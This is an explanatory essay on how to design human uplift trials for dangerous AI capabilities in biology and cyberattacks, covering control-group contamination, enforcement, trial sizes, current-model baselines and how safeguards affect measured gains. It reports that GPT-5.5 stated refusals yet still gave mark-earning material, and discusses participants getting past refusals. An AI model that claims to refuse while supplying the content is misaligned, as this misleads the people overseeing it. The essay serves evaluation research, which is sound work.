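Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six were about biology, and seven were about how models might help an attacker. The interviewees expected that three of the studies would never be published, so some of this experience is hard to find elsewhere. But only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although such companies also run uplift trials.

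To the interviewees, choosing a control group meant deciding what the model replaces. They wanted researchers to name the earlier tools or way of working, and to adopt standard sets of resources for control groups in common settings such as academic research. When the right comparison is unclear, they suggested consulting scientists or the people who will use the result.

They also described two ways in which AI help reaches a control group: contamination, where control participants use a forbidden model themselves, and spillover, where they pick up its advice from someone in the other group, for instance over lunch. Longer and more realistic studies carry a greater risk of both. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where a patient in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug.

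Participants also differ in their skill with AI, which complicates the results. An interviewee from an AI company thought that someone who had never used a chatbot would show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of learning to use one. Researchers can measure this skill before they assign people to groups, balance the groups on it, or train everyone to use AI.

### The arithmetic of contamination

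Suppose that people average 30 points on a test without a model and 50 with one, so the true gain is 20. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model and gets the full benefit, the control group averages

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35

and the study reports a gain of 15 points instead of 20. In general, if a share c of the control group does this,

measured gain = (1 − c) × true gain

The formula assumes that the rule-breakers benefit as much as the average person in the treatment group, that the other controls get no AI help at all, and that everyone in the treatment group uses the model. If the rule-breakers benefit most, gaining 40 points each, they raise the control average to 40 and the measured gain falls to 10.

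Partial help also lowers the measured gain. If a fraction c of the control group breaks the rules and gets only a fraction f of the benefit, the measured gain is (1 − cf) times the true gain. AI summaries in search results might give everyone in the control group a quarter of the benefit, which would lower the measured gain as much as if a quarter of them cheated and got the full benefit.

Contamination also makes an effect harder to detect. To detect a gain of 15 points as reliably as one of 20, a study needs about 1.8 times as many participants if the spread of scores is the same. A study of the median size, 110 participants, would need about 196.

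When a developer tests an unreleased model, control participants can't get access to it, but they can still cheat by using existing models. In the earlier invented example, novices score 35 with the new model, 27.7 with existing models and 5.1 with web search. If a quarter of the web-search group secretly uses existing models, that group averages 10.75 and the study reports an uplift of about 24 points. The true uplift is 29.9 points over web search and 7.3 over existing models, so the reported figure doesn't measure either one.

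*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment outside the dangerous domains and estimates that 13% of the control group used AI against the rules. For 6%, the evidence was direct, such as emojis, bullet points or pieces of a chatbot conversation in their text. Another 7% had abrupt changes in word count like those of people using the assistant. The researchers checked only the 31% of the control group who had left the task page, so they could have missed anyone who used a phone without leaving it. They could also have wrongly flagged someone who pasted in their own notes.

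The study describes its estimates as conservative because cheating makes the measured benefit too small. That is reasonable for a claim that AI helps people work, but in a dangerous-knowledge evaluation, underestimating the benefit makes a model look safer than it is.

### Correcting for people who break the rules

Interviewees mentioned removing rule-breakers from the data as one remedy to Paskov and colleagues, but this can make the estimate worse. Suppose the quarter of controls who cheat are weak participants who would have scored 10 alone and score 30 with the model. The control average is still 35, and the measured gain is 15. Removing the cheaters raises the control average to 36.7 and lowers the measured gain to 13.3, further from the true gain of 20. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and removing people from only one of them undoes that.

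*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, therefore advises researchers to compare people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people who follow their assignment. The simplest way is to divide the measured gain by the difference in AI use between the groups. In the productivity experiment, that difference was about 70 percentage points, because some people with access to the assistant didn't use it. A measured gain of 14 points would imply an effect of 20 points among people who followed their assignment. If the researchers missed some of the cheating, the real difference in use was smaller and this estimate is too low.

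### Enforcing the rule

Most of the methods in use block one route to a model and leave others open.

| Method | What it prevents or reveals | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off AI answers in search | Accidental reading of AI summaries | Deliberate use of a chatbot |
| Locked-down laptops and blocked sites | Use of known AI tools on study devices | Use of other devices; model-written text on ordinary pages |
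| Monitoring | Use of AI on the devices or accounts that researchers can see | Use elsewhere |
| Separating the groups | Sharing of answers and methods | Direct use of a model |
| An amnesty after the study | Cheating that participants are willing to admit | Cheating that they still hide |

In an amnesty, researchers promise participants that they can admit to breaking the rules without being penalized. The answers help the researchers estimate c, even if they keep the people who broke the rules in the main analysis.

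Hong and colleagues enforced the rule strictly in their laboratory trial. They issued laptops and phones, used firewalls to block AI summaries and all the language-model tools they knew of, and kept the two groups in separate spaces. They also forbade participants to study the tasks at home. But the trial's 39 four-hour sessions covered only 156 of the 1,344 hours in eight weeks. For the remaining hours, the researchers had to rely on participants to follow the rules.

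Their control participants could read online forums but could not post on them, or use email or messaging to get help. Someone in 2022 with only an internet connection could have asked a forum for advice, so in that respect the control group had fewer resources than people had before ChatGPT. This could make the uplift look larger.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They had control participants search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged the use of models on the study's platform. They couldn't rule out that participants used models elsewhere, but argued that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

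Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend pay that produces similar motivation, including bonuses for reaching milestones. They acknowledge that bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. A study that pays for results therefore needs stricter enforcement than one that pays by the hour.

### Controls who give up or try harder

Participants can easily tell whether they have a chatbot, and being denied one may change how hard they work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two opposite reactions. In resentful demoralisation, people in the control group become discouraged and make less effort, which inflates the measured gain from AI. In compensatory rivalry, they work harder to show that they can do without AI, which shrinks the measured gain.

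In the example with true scores of 30 and 50, discouraged controls who scored 25 would produce a gain of 25 points, while determined ones who scored 35 would produce a gain of 15. A control group in which a quarter of the people cheated would also produce a gain of 15, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone which happened. The errors can also cancel out. If cheating adds five points to the control average and discouragement takes five away, the study reports the correct gain of 20 by luck.

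The guidelines give examples of these reactions but don't estimate how large they usually are. They recommend recording active and idle time, revisions and other signs of effort, and giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. They also suggest offering the control group access to the AI afterwards for fairness, which might also reduce resentment.

Hong and colleagues asked participants about their workload throughout the trial, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. This is some evidence against a large difference in motivation, although people may not judge their own effort accurately. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more convinced that language models would have helped, while the group with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped.

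### People who are used to working with models

Even with perfect enforcement, control participants who temporarily lose their usual tools may not perform like people who never had them. A student who has taken every technical question to a chatbot for three years may be out of practice at finding and judging papers. The guidelines list loss of skill among the harms a trial should look for, and note that such harms may appear only once the tool is gone. If the control group had lost skills in this way, it would score lower than a group from before language models, and the study would overstate uplift over a pre-AI baseline.

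Conversely, participants may have learned some biology from a chatbot before the study, and no firewall can remove what they remember. That would raise the control group's scores and make the uplift look smaller than it is. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. Comparing today's two groups can't show which one is, because both have the same history of chatbot use.

Recruiting people who have hardly used language models, and so best represent a world without them, would reduce both problems. But random assignment draws both groups from the same pool, so the treatment group would also consist of beginners, who may get little out of a model. The study would therefore be a poor test of what a skilled user can do with one.

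Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in the use of language models before assigning them to groups. This was fair, because any knowledge gained from the training reached both groups. But the control group had therefore just practised using tools that it was not allowed to use in the trial. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that previous experience with language models changed the effect of having access to them, though 153 participants could easily be too few to detect such a difference.

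### Reusing old human scores

A developer can avoid recruiting and policing a new control group by using scores from people who took the test earlier. If they took it before language models were common, the models are also less likely to have influenced them. McCaslin and colleagues note that human scores are a more static reference point than the scores of the latest models. A fixed score also avoids the ratcheting described earlier, which a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem.

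The main drawback of reusing old scores is the loss of random assignment. An old score is a baseline rather than a control result, so a new group's scores may differ because of differences in the participants, their pay or the time they had. Old scores from people using models also become outdated. The practitioner who spoke of the boiling frog also pointed out that the same people might perform differently six months later because they would know the technology better.

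Test questions also leak. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. A group tested after a leak has an advantage over one tested before it, and a new model may have been trained on the questions. In both cases, the improvement over the old score looks larger than it is.

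Most recent tests have no human scores from before ChatGPT. SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, so the virologists' average of 22.1% reflects work without AI only to the extent that they didn't use it. A developer could check whether an old score still holds by giving the test to a small new group under the original conditions, but it would have to keep that group from using language models too.

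## What trials with internet-only controls have found

Researchers have run several trials in which the control group could search the web but not use language models. Models helped novices a great deal on written tests, but the gains in a physical laboratory and in simulated cyberattacks were small or uncertain. Most of these trials were too small to detect anything but a large effect, so their null results don't rule out smaller ones. Anthropic's trials, some of which compare several models, are discussed later.

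### The first trials, with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five written tasks in a live, supervised session of up to five hours, and OpenAI tracked their web searches, so control participants had little opportunity to use a model secretly. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it on a ten-point scale.

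GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and by 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save people time either. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that expertise helps people use a model.

RAND, an American research institute, had published a similar study shortly before, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. It used teams instead of individuals and gave them much more time. It concluded that language models did not yet make such information easier to obtain, whereas OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts a little. The results are closer than these conclusions suggest, since neither study found a gain that clearly exceeded chance.

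### Large gains on written tests

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biology experiments. The ten without science backgrounds usually had up to 90 minutes for each written or multiple-choice question. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, with or without models, with a time limit of 5 or 13 hours. The researchers relied on search settings, logs and trust to keep models out of the control condition.

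The main odds ratio, which compares novices with and without models, is 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For someone who gets 5% of questions right with web search, this range means a score of 12% to 27% with models. Even the low end is more than double the original score, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

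The scores on individual tests are less certain. The virology test had 60 questions, with two participants answering each. If half the answers came from each condition, the web-search score of 5.1% represents about three correct answers, and one more would have raised it by 1.7 points.

Novices with language models scored higher on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The largest gap was on a coding task, where the mean score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

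The exception was a long, computer-based virology task, on which novices scored 58.2% with web search and 53.4% with models. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding information to interpreting it, which removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, a control group with better sources would have closed some of the gap on the other tests too. But this was one task with about 15 participants, and the researchers had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part of it because of an error in the instructions.

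Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Besides leading on virology, the novices scored 41.3% on human pathogens to the experts' 31.0%, but on molecular biology they scored 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The novices could also spend three to six times as long on each question. With the same time or the same models, the experts might well have beaten the novices.

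### Models that outscored the people using them

The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On most of the sets for which Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model alone had the highest score.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

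Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, because researchers can identify that model only after scoring the answers, while participants had to choose among several models without knowing which would do best on a given test.

The novices' own decisions probably mattered as well. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, presumably because someone who can't judge an answer about virology will sometimes replace a right one with a wrong one. Even when novices with models said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control condition.

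Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended questions. Another possible reason is that people had up to four hours and a search engine for each question, while the models answered from a single prompt. Leaked questions may also have helped a few participants.

A trial with inexperienced users can understate what people will be able to do once they learn when to trust a model. As users gain this experience, a baseline measured with current models can also rise, even if nobody releases a new model.

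### Small and uncertain gains in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far of whether people can do laboratory biology, rather than just answer questions about it. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The control group of 76 could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, without instruction from staff.

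The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the control group and four in the group with models completed all three.

| Task | Web search | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
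| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Hong and colleagues report the differences and the ratios between the groups, from which some of the success rates in the table follow.

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero. Cell culture comes closest to a clear gain, and the group with models also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture results were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out people who dropped out after random assignment weakens this evidence. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, so if models had no effect and the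 tests were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the language models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. They put the chance of some improvement at about 85%.

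The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. A separate analysis of each task put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

Records of how participants used the models suggest why the gains were limited. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better at cell culture.

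Secret use of models by the control group is unlikely to explain the result. Four of the 76 admitted using AI tools in at most a quarter of sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Even if they had got the full benefit of a model in those sessions, the measured gain would have been only about 1% smaller. Some use may have gone unreported.

A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had results more favourable to the models. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees without laboratory experience and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them work, so it would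 have been difficult for anyone in the internet-only group to use a model secretly.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After those who failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. If o1 had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time.

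In the pilot, most of the control group eventually succeeded, which left little room for a model to improve on web search, the opposite of the problem in the larger trial. Experts had helped participants who got stuck, so the final success rates partly reflect human advice.

Neither laboratory trial tested whether someone could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. Both used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

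### Cyberattacks and levels of skill

RAND ran a cybersecurity trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 participants who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control groups had none. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of challenges representing a complete operation.

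Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about uplift. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these speedups were not statistically significant.

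AI helped novices most at the start of a chain of steps. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, rather than improving their work equally at every stage. If so, its main effect may be to increase the number of people who seriously attempt an attack, which a test of only the later steps would miss.

The difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain is consistent with AI helping less skilled people more, but the trial was too small to establish this. Its estimates for completing whole attack chains were generally not statistically significant. If about half of participants complete a chain, reliably detecting an 18-point gain requires about 120 people per group, and this trial had fewer than 80 per group across all skill levels. Reliably detecting the 13-point difference between novices' and technical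 participants' gains would require about 470 people in each of four groups.

Refusals may also have reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The laboratory participants, by contrast, had models without safety classifiers, and OpenAI's experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. The gain over web search depends partly on the safeguards on the treatment group's models, so two studies with the same control condition may still not be comparable.

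Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of their participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weak evidence that safeguards had no effect, because people don't always write down their difficulties. The researchers also used language models to code participants' comments, and this coding recorded refusals for about 22% of the control group, even though that group had no models to refuse them.

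### What a null result can rule out

The main result from Hong and colleagues does not rule out a real effect of models. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core tasks ran from 9.9 percentage points in favour of web search to 6.9 in favour of models. Since 6.6% of the control group succeeded, the data are compatible with models having doubled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% for the control group and 27% for the group with models. The actual rates were 6.6% for the control group and 5.2% for the group with models.

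The researchers' planning assumptions were wrong mainly on the harder tasks. They had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would assemble DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only about 18% and 12% did. Because success was so rare, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if models had tripled the odds, the chance of detecting the effect would have been only 73%.

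To support a claim that a model gives no important uplift, researchers can set a margin before the trial, which is the largest gain they would accept. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below that margin. Drug researchers use a similar method to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

Hong and colleagues tested only whether models improved performance, and did not set a margin in advance for what would count as an unacceptable gain. The top of their interval is 6.9 points, so the trial would have ruled out an unacceptable gain if the margin had been 10 points, but would have been inconclusive if it had been 5. Choosing a margin now would not be a fair test, because anyone who has seen the interval knows that any margin above 6.9 points would pass.

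To set a margin, a developer must say how much uplift it would accept, and nobody has a well-supported figure. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the field needed research on how large an effect would matter. As a provisional measure, it counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the increases were again not significant.

A margin also shifts the burden of proof. In an ordinary trial, the burden is on whoever claims an effect, which makes sense when a drug company claims a benefit. Under the same rule in a safety evaluation, a developer benefits from running a small trial, because it is less likely to find a harmful effect. If the developer instead has to show that the gain is below a margin, a small trial will usually fail because its interval will be too wide.

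Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather avoid significance tests because, they argue, people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They think researchers should instead record each mistake and watch how people use the model. In their preliminary work, an earlier ChatGPT system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error, and observing it suggests where a newer model might help more. But watching five people cannot show how often a model would turn failure into success, which a developer needs to estimate before release.

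### How many people a trial needs

For a task that people either complete or fail, the approximate number needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average success rate across the two groups and d is the true difference between their success rates, both as fractions. A trial with n people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

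If 30% of the control group and 50% of the group with a model succeed, the average success rate p is 0.4 and the difference d is 0.2. The trial then needs 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.04 = 96 people in each group. If the rates are 45% and 50%, it needs about 1,600 in each group. The difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Trials of very hard tasks need more people to detect the same relative improvement. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 25% to 50% takes 60 people per group, while detecting one from 5% to 10% takes 444. The laboratory trial, where the control group's success rate was 6.6%, would have needed about 330 people per group to detect a doubling, more than four times as many as it had.

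Solving the formula for d gives the smallest gain that a trial of a given size can reliably detect. The figures in the table apply to a pass-or-fail outcome on which about half of the participants succeed. They are approximate, especially for the smallest trial.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 | 89 points |
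| OpenAI, experts only | 25 | 40 points |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 or 77 | 23 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues, all skill levels | 78 or 79 | 23 points |

The formula also gives the trial size needed to rule out a gain of d or more, assuming models make no difference. When about half of the participants succeed, ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 people per group.

Giving the control group current models means a trial needs many more participants, because the difference that researchers have to detect is smaller. If 30% of people succeed with web search, 45% with existing models and 50% with a new model, a trial needs 192 people in total to compare the new model with web search, and about 3,200 to compare it with existing models.

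In a trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues, each participant would spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The comparison with web search would take about 30,000 hours of participants' time, and the comparison with existing models about 500,000. At the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid for written tasks, participants' pay alone would cost about $840,000 for the first comparison and $14 million for the second.

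Researchers can reduce these numbers somewhat by scoring partial progress instead of only success and failure, or by having each participant work under both conditions, as the ten novices did on the written tests. Switching conditions is harder in a laboratory, because someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help keeps that skill after losing access to the model.

If a developer gave the control group current models but kept the trial at its original size of 96 people per group, the trial would miss the five-point gain in the example about nine times out of ten. The developer would then report no significant difference between the new model and the existing ones, even though the new model was better.

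## How to give a comparison group current language models

A control group with existing language models is easier to police than an internet-only group, because its participants are allowed to use chatbots. But the condition is also much vaguer, so researchers have to decide which models to include, with what safeguards, and how skilled the users should be. Any of these choices could change the baseline by more than the gain the researchers are trying to measure.

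### Which models count as available

A model counts as available if the attacker under study could get and use it on a stated date. The control condition should include each available model in the form that attacker would have.

Commercial models come with their safeguards on. Open-weight models may also refuse some requests, but users can often remove that behaviour with further training. Most people cannot get access to restricted models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A control group with GLM-5.3 that month would have had a tool most attackers lacked, which would have made a new model look less useful by comparison.

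The best open-weight models are usually months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

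In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, in simulated attacks on a whole network. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made little effort to optimise them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, but level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, on overall ability.

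AISI warns against applying its result to other subjects, so a biology evaluator needs a separate measurement. The nonprofit SaferAI estimates that GLM-5.2 is also only a few months behind on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability if the best closed models have just improved a lot. In July 2026, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, the leading US models achieved the most serious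 outcome on 20 on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. They therefore compared a model that anyone would soon be able to download with versions that hardly anyone can use. For an ordinary attacker, the gap may be much smaller, and an older model that answers everything could even be more useful than a newer one that refuses. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

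For most threats, the best choice is to give the control group both the leading commercial models as sold and the leading open-weight models with their refusals removed, because a real attacker could switch between them. The control group should get restricted models only if the attacker could plausibly have access to them, as an employee of a vetted security company might.

Price can also affect which model is most useful. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Someone with $100 could pay for one run with Opus or 84 with DeepSeek. A study should therefore state how much participants can spend.

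### How skilled the users should be

Two groups with the same models can get very different results. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use a newly released model after a few more years of practice. An ordinary trial measures current skill, but safety decisions often depend on that later skill.

Researchers can measure people's current skill at using models by recruiting participants who resemble the attackers and letting them use models as they usually do. Estimating later skill requires training the participants. They should practise on similar questions and see the right answers afterwards, so that they learn when a model is likely to be wrong. If scores are still rising when the training ends, the trial will understate what experienced users can do.

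Researchers should also decide which ways of using a model to teach the comparison group. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment on creative work in which the best way to use a model depended on the user. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stuck too closely to it.

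Familiarity can also bias a trial of a new model. Participants may have used the existing models for years and the new one for an hour, which would make the new model look less helpful than it will be once people are used to it. Giving each group the same number of hours to practice with its own tools reduces this bias but can't remove it.

### The higher of two scores

Even trained people may score lower than the model they are using, as the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often did, so their score can understate what is already reachable. An evaluator can deal with this by taking the higher of two scores as the reference:

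R = max(H, M)

Here H is the average score of people with existing models, and M is the score of the best existing model alone. An invented example shows how this changes the result.

| | Existing models | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People with the models | 30 | 42 |
| Best model alone | 45 | 50 |
| Higher of the two | 45 | 50 |

People score 12 points higher with the new model, but the best score that either people or a model can reach rises by only five points, from 45 to 50. People could already have achieved much of their gain by copying answers from a good existing model.

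The evaluator must use the higher of two scores, people with the model or the model alone, for both the new model and existing models. Comparing people with the new model (42) to the best existing model alone (45) would make the new model look worse, even though it scores higher on both measures.

The main objection to using R is that real attackers are not ideal users. They may not know which model is best, and they may reject its correct answers. If the new model is easier to use or explains its answers better, it could give many people an ability that only skilled users could get from the old models. In the example, people's scores would rise by 12 points after the release, and a developer that reported only the five-point gain would hide most of that increase.

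Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence that a more accurate model can make a person and model together less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong. Presumably, a new model could also be no more accurate than the old one by itself but much better at helping people, and only H would show this.

R is not an upper limit either, since people and models sometimes do better together than alone. In one study that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people and AI together judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. For physical laboratory work, a language model has no score of its own, so only H is available.

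A developer should therefore report both figures. The gain in H is the better estimate of what release would do for people as they are now, while R is a check on whether someone could already have reached the same score.

M is also easy to overestimate. Suppose ten existing models all have a true score of 40 and each measurement has a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured scores will be about 44.6 on average, just by luck. An evaluator can avoid this by using half the questions to choose the best model and the other half to score it.

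The opposite mistake is to put less effort into the old models than into the new one. A better prompt, more tools or more computing time can all raise a model's score. If a developer spends weeks getting the best out of its new model and only an afternoon on its competitors' models, it will overstate what the new model adds.

### Separating the model from its safeguards

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off and compared it with GPT-5.4 results that included the effect of safety classifiers. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests, but the missing filter could explain the difference, so SecureBio drew no firm conclusion about how the model would behave after release.

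An uplift trial has the same problem if safeguards block the control group while the treatment group gets an unrestricted model. The groups then differ in two respects, and a single comparison can't separate them. A trial with four groups can. These are invented average scores:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 32 |
| New model | 24 | 40 |

If a developer compared only the old model with safeguards and the new one without them, it would report a gain of 20 points. In the full table, removing the old model's safeguards accounts for 12 of those points (32 − 20), and switching to the new model accounts for the other eight (40 − 32).

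With safeguards on in both cases, the new model adds only four points (24 − 20). This figure applies to users who can't get past the safeguards. If users can get past them on both models, or if someone steals the weights, the eight-point gain applies. The gains differ because the new model's safeguards lower its users' scores by 16 points, four more than the old model's do.

The remaining comparison is between the new model with safeguards (24) and the old one without (32). It matters when the old model is open-weight, because an attacker can already use it without restrictions. An attacker who switched to the new model would do eight points worse, though using both might still help.

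Researchers should also say whether "safeguards off" means that they removed only the outside filters or also the refusals trained into the model. Even without the content filter, GPT-5.5 often refused tasks that involved biological design tools. On a planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but often went on to give material that earned marks, so researchers should score the participant's final answer whether or not the model refused along the way.

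Leaving refused questions out of a model's score can also mislead. Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test when SecureBio counted only the questions each model answered, but Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the test. A control group with only Opus 4 would probably have got little help.

Some future safeguards may not involve refusals. Scale Labs, which worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, suggests that models could give plausible but wrong answers to high-risk questions. Counting refusals would not detect this safeguard, but comparing scores with safeguards on and off would show its effect.

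Four groups need many more participants than two, and outside researchers usually can't switch off a company's safeguards. A developer can first run the models alone under all four conditions, which is much cheaper, and then decide which differences are worth testing with people.

### Versions and dates

Commercial models can change during a study. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Such a change biases the comparison if it affects one group more than the other. The comparison may still be fair if both groups are affected equally, but the result then applies to a changing product rather than a particular model.

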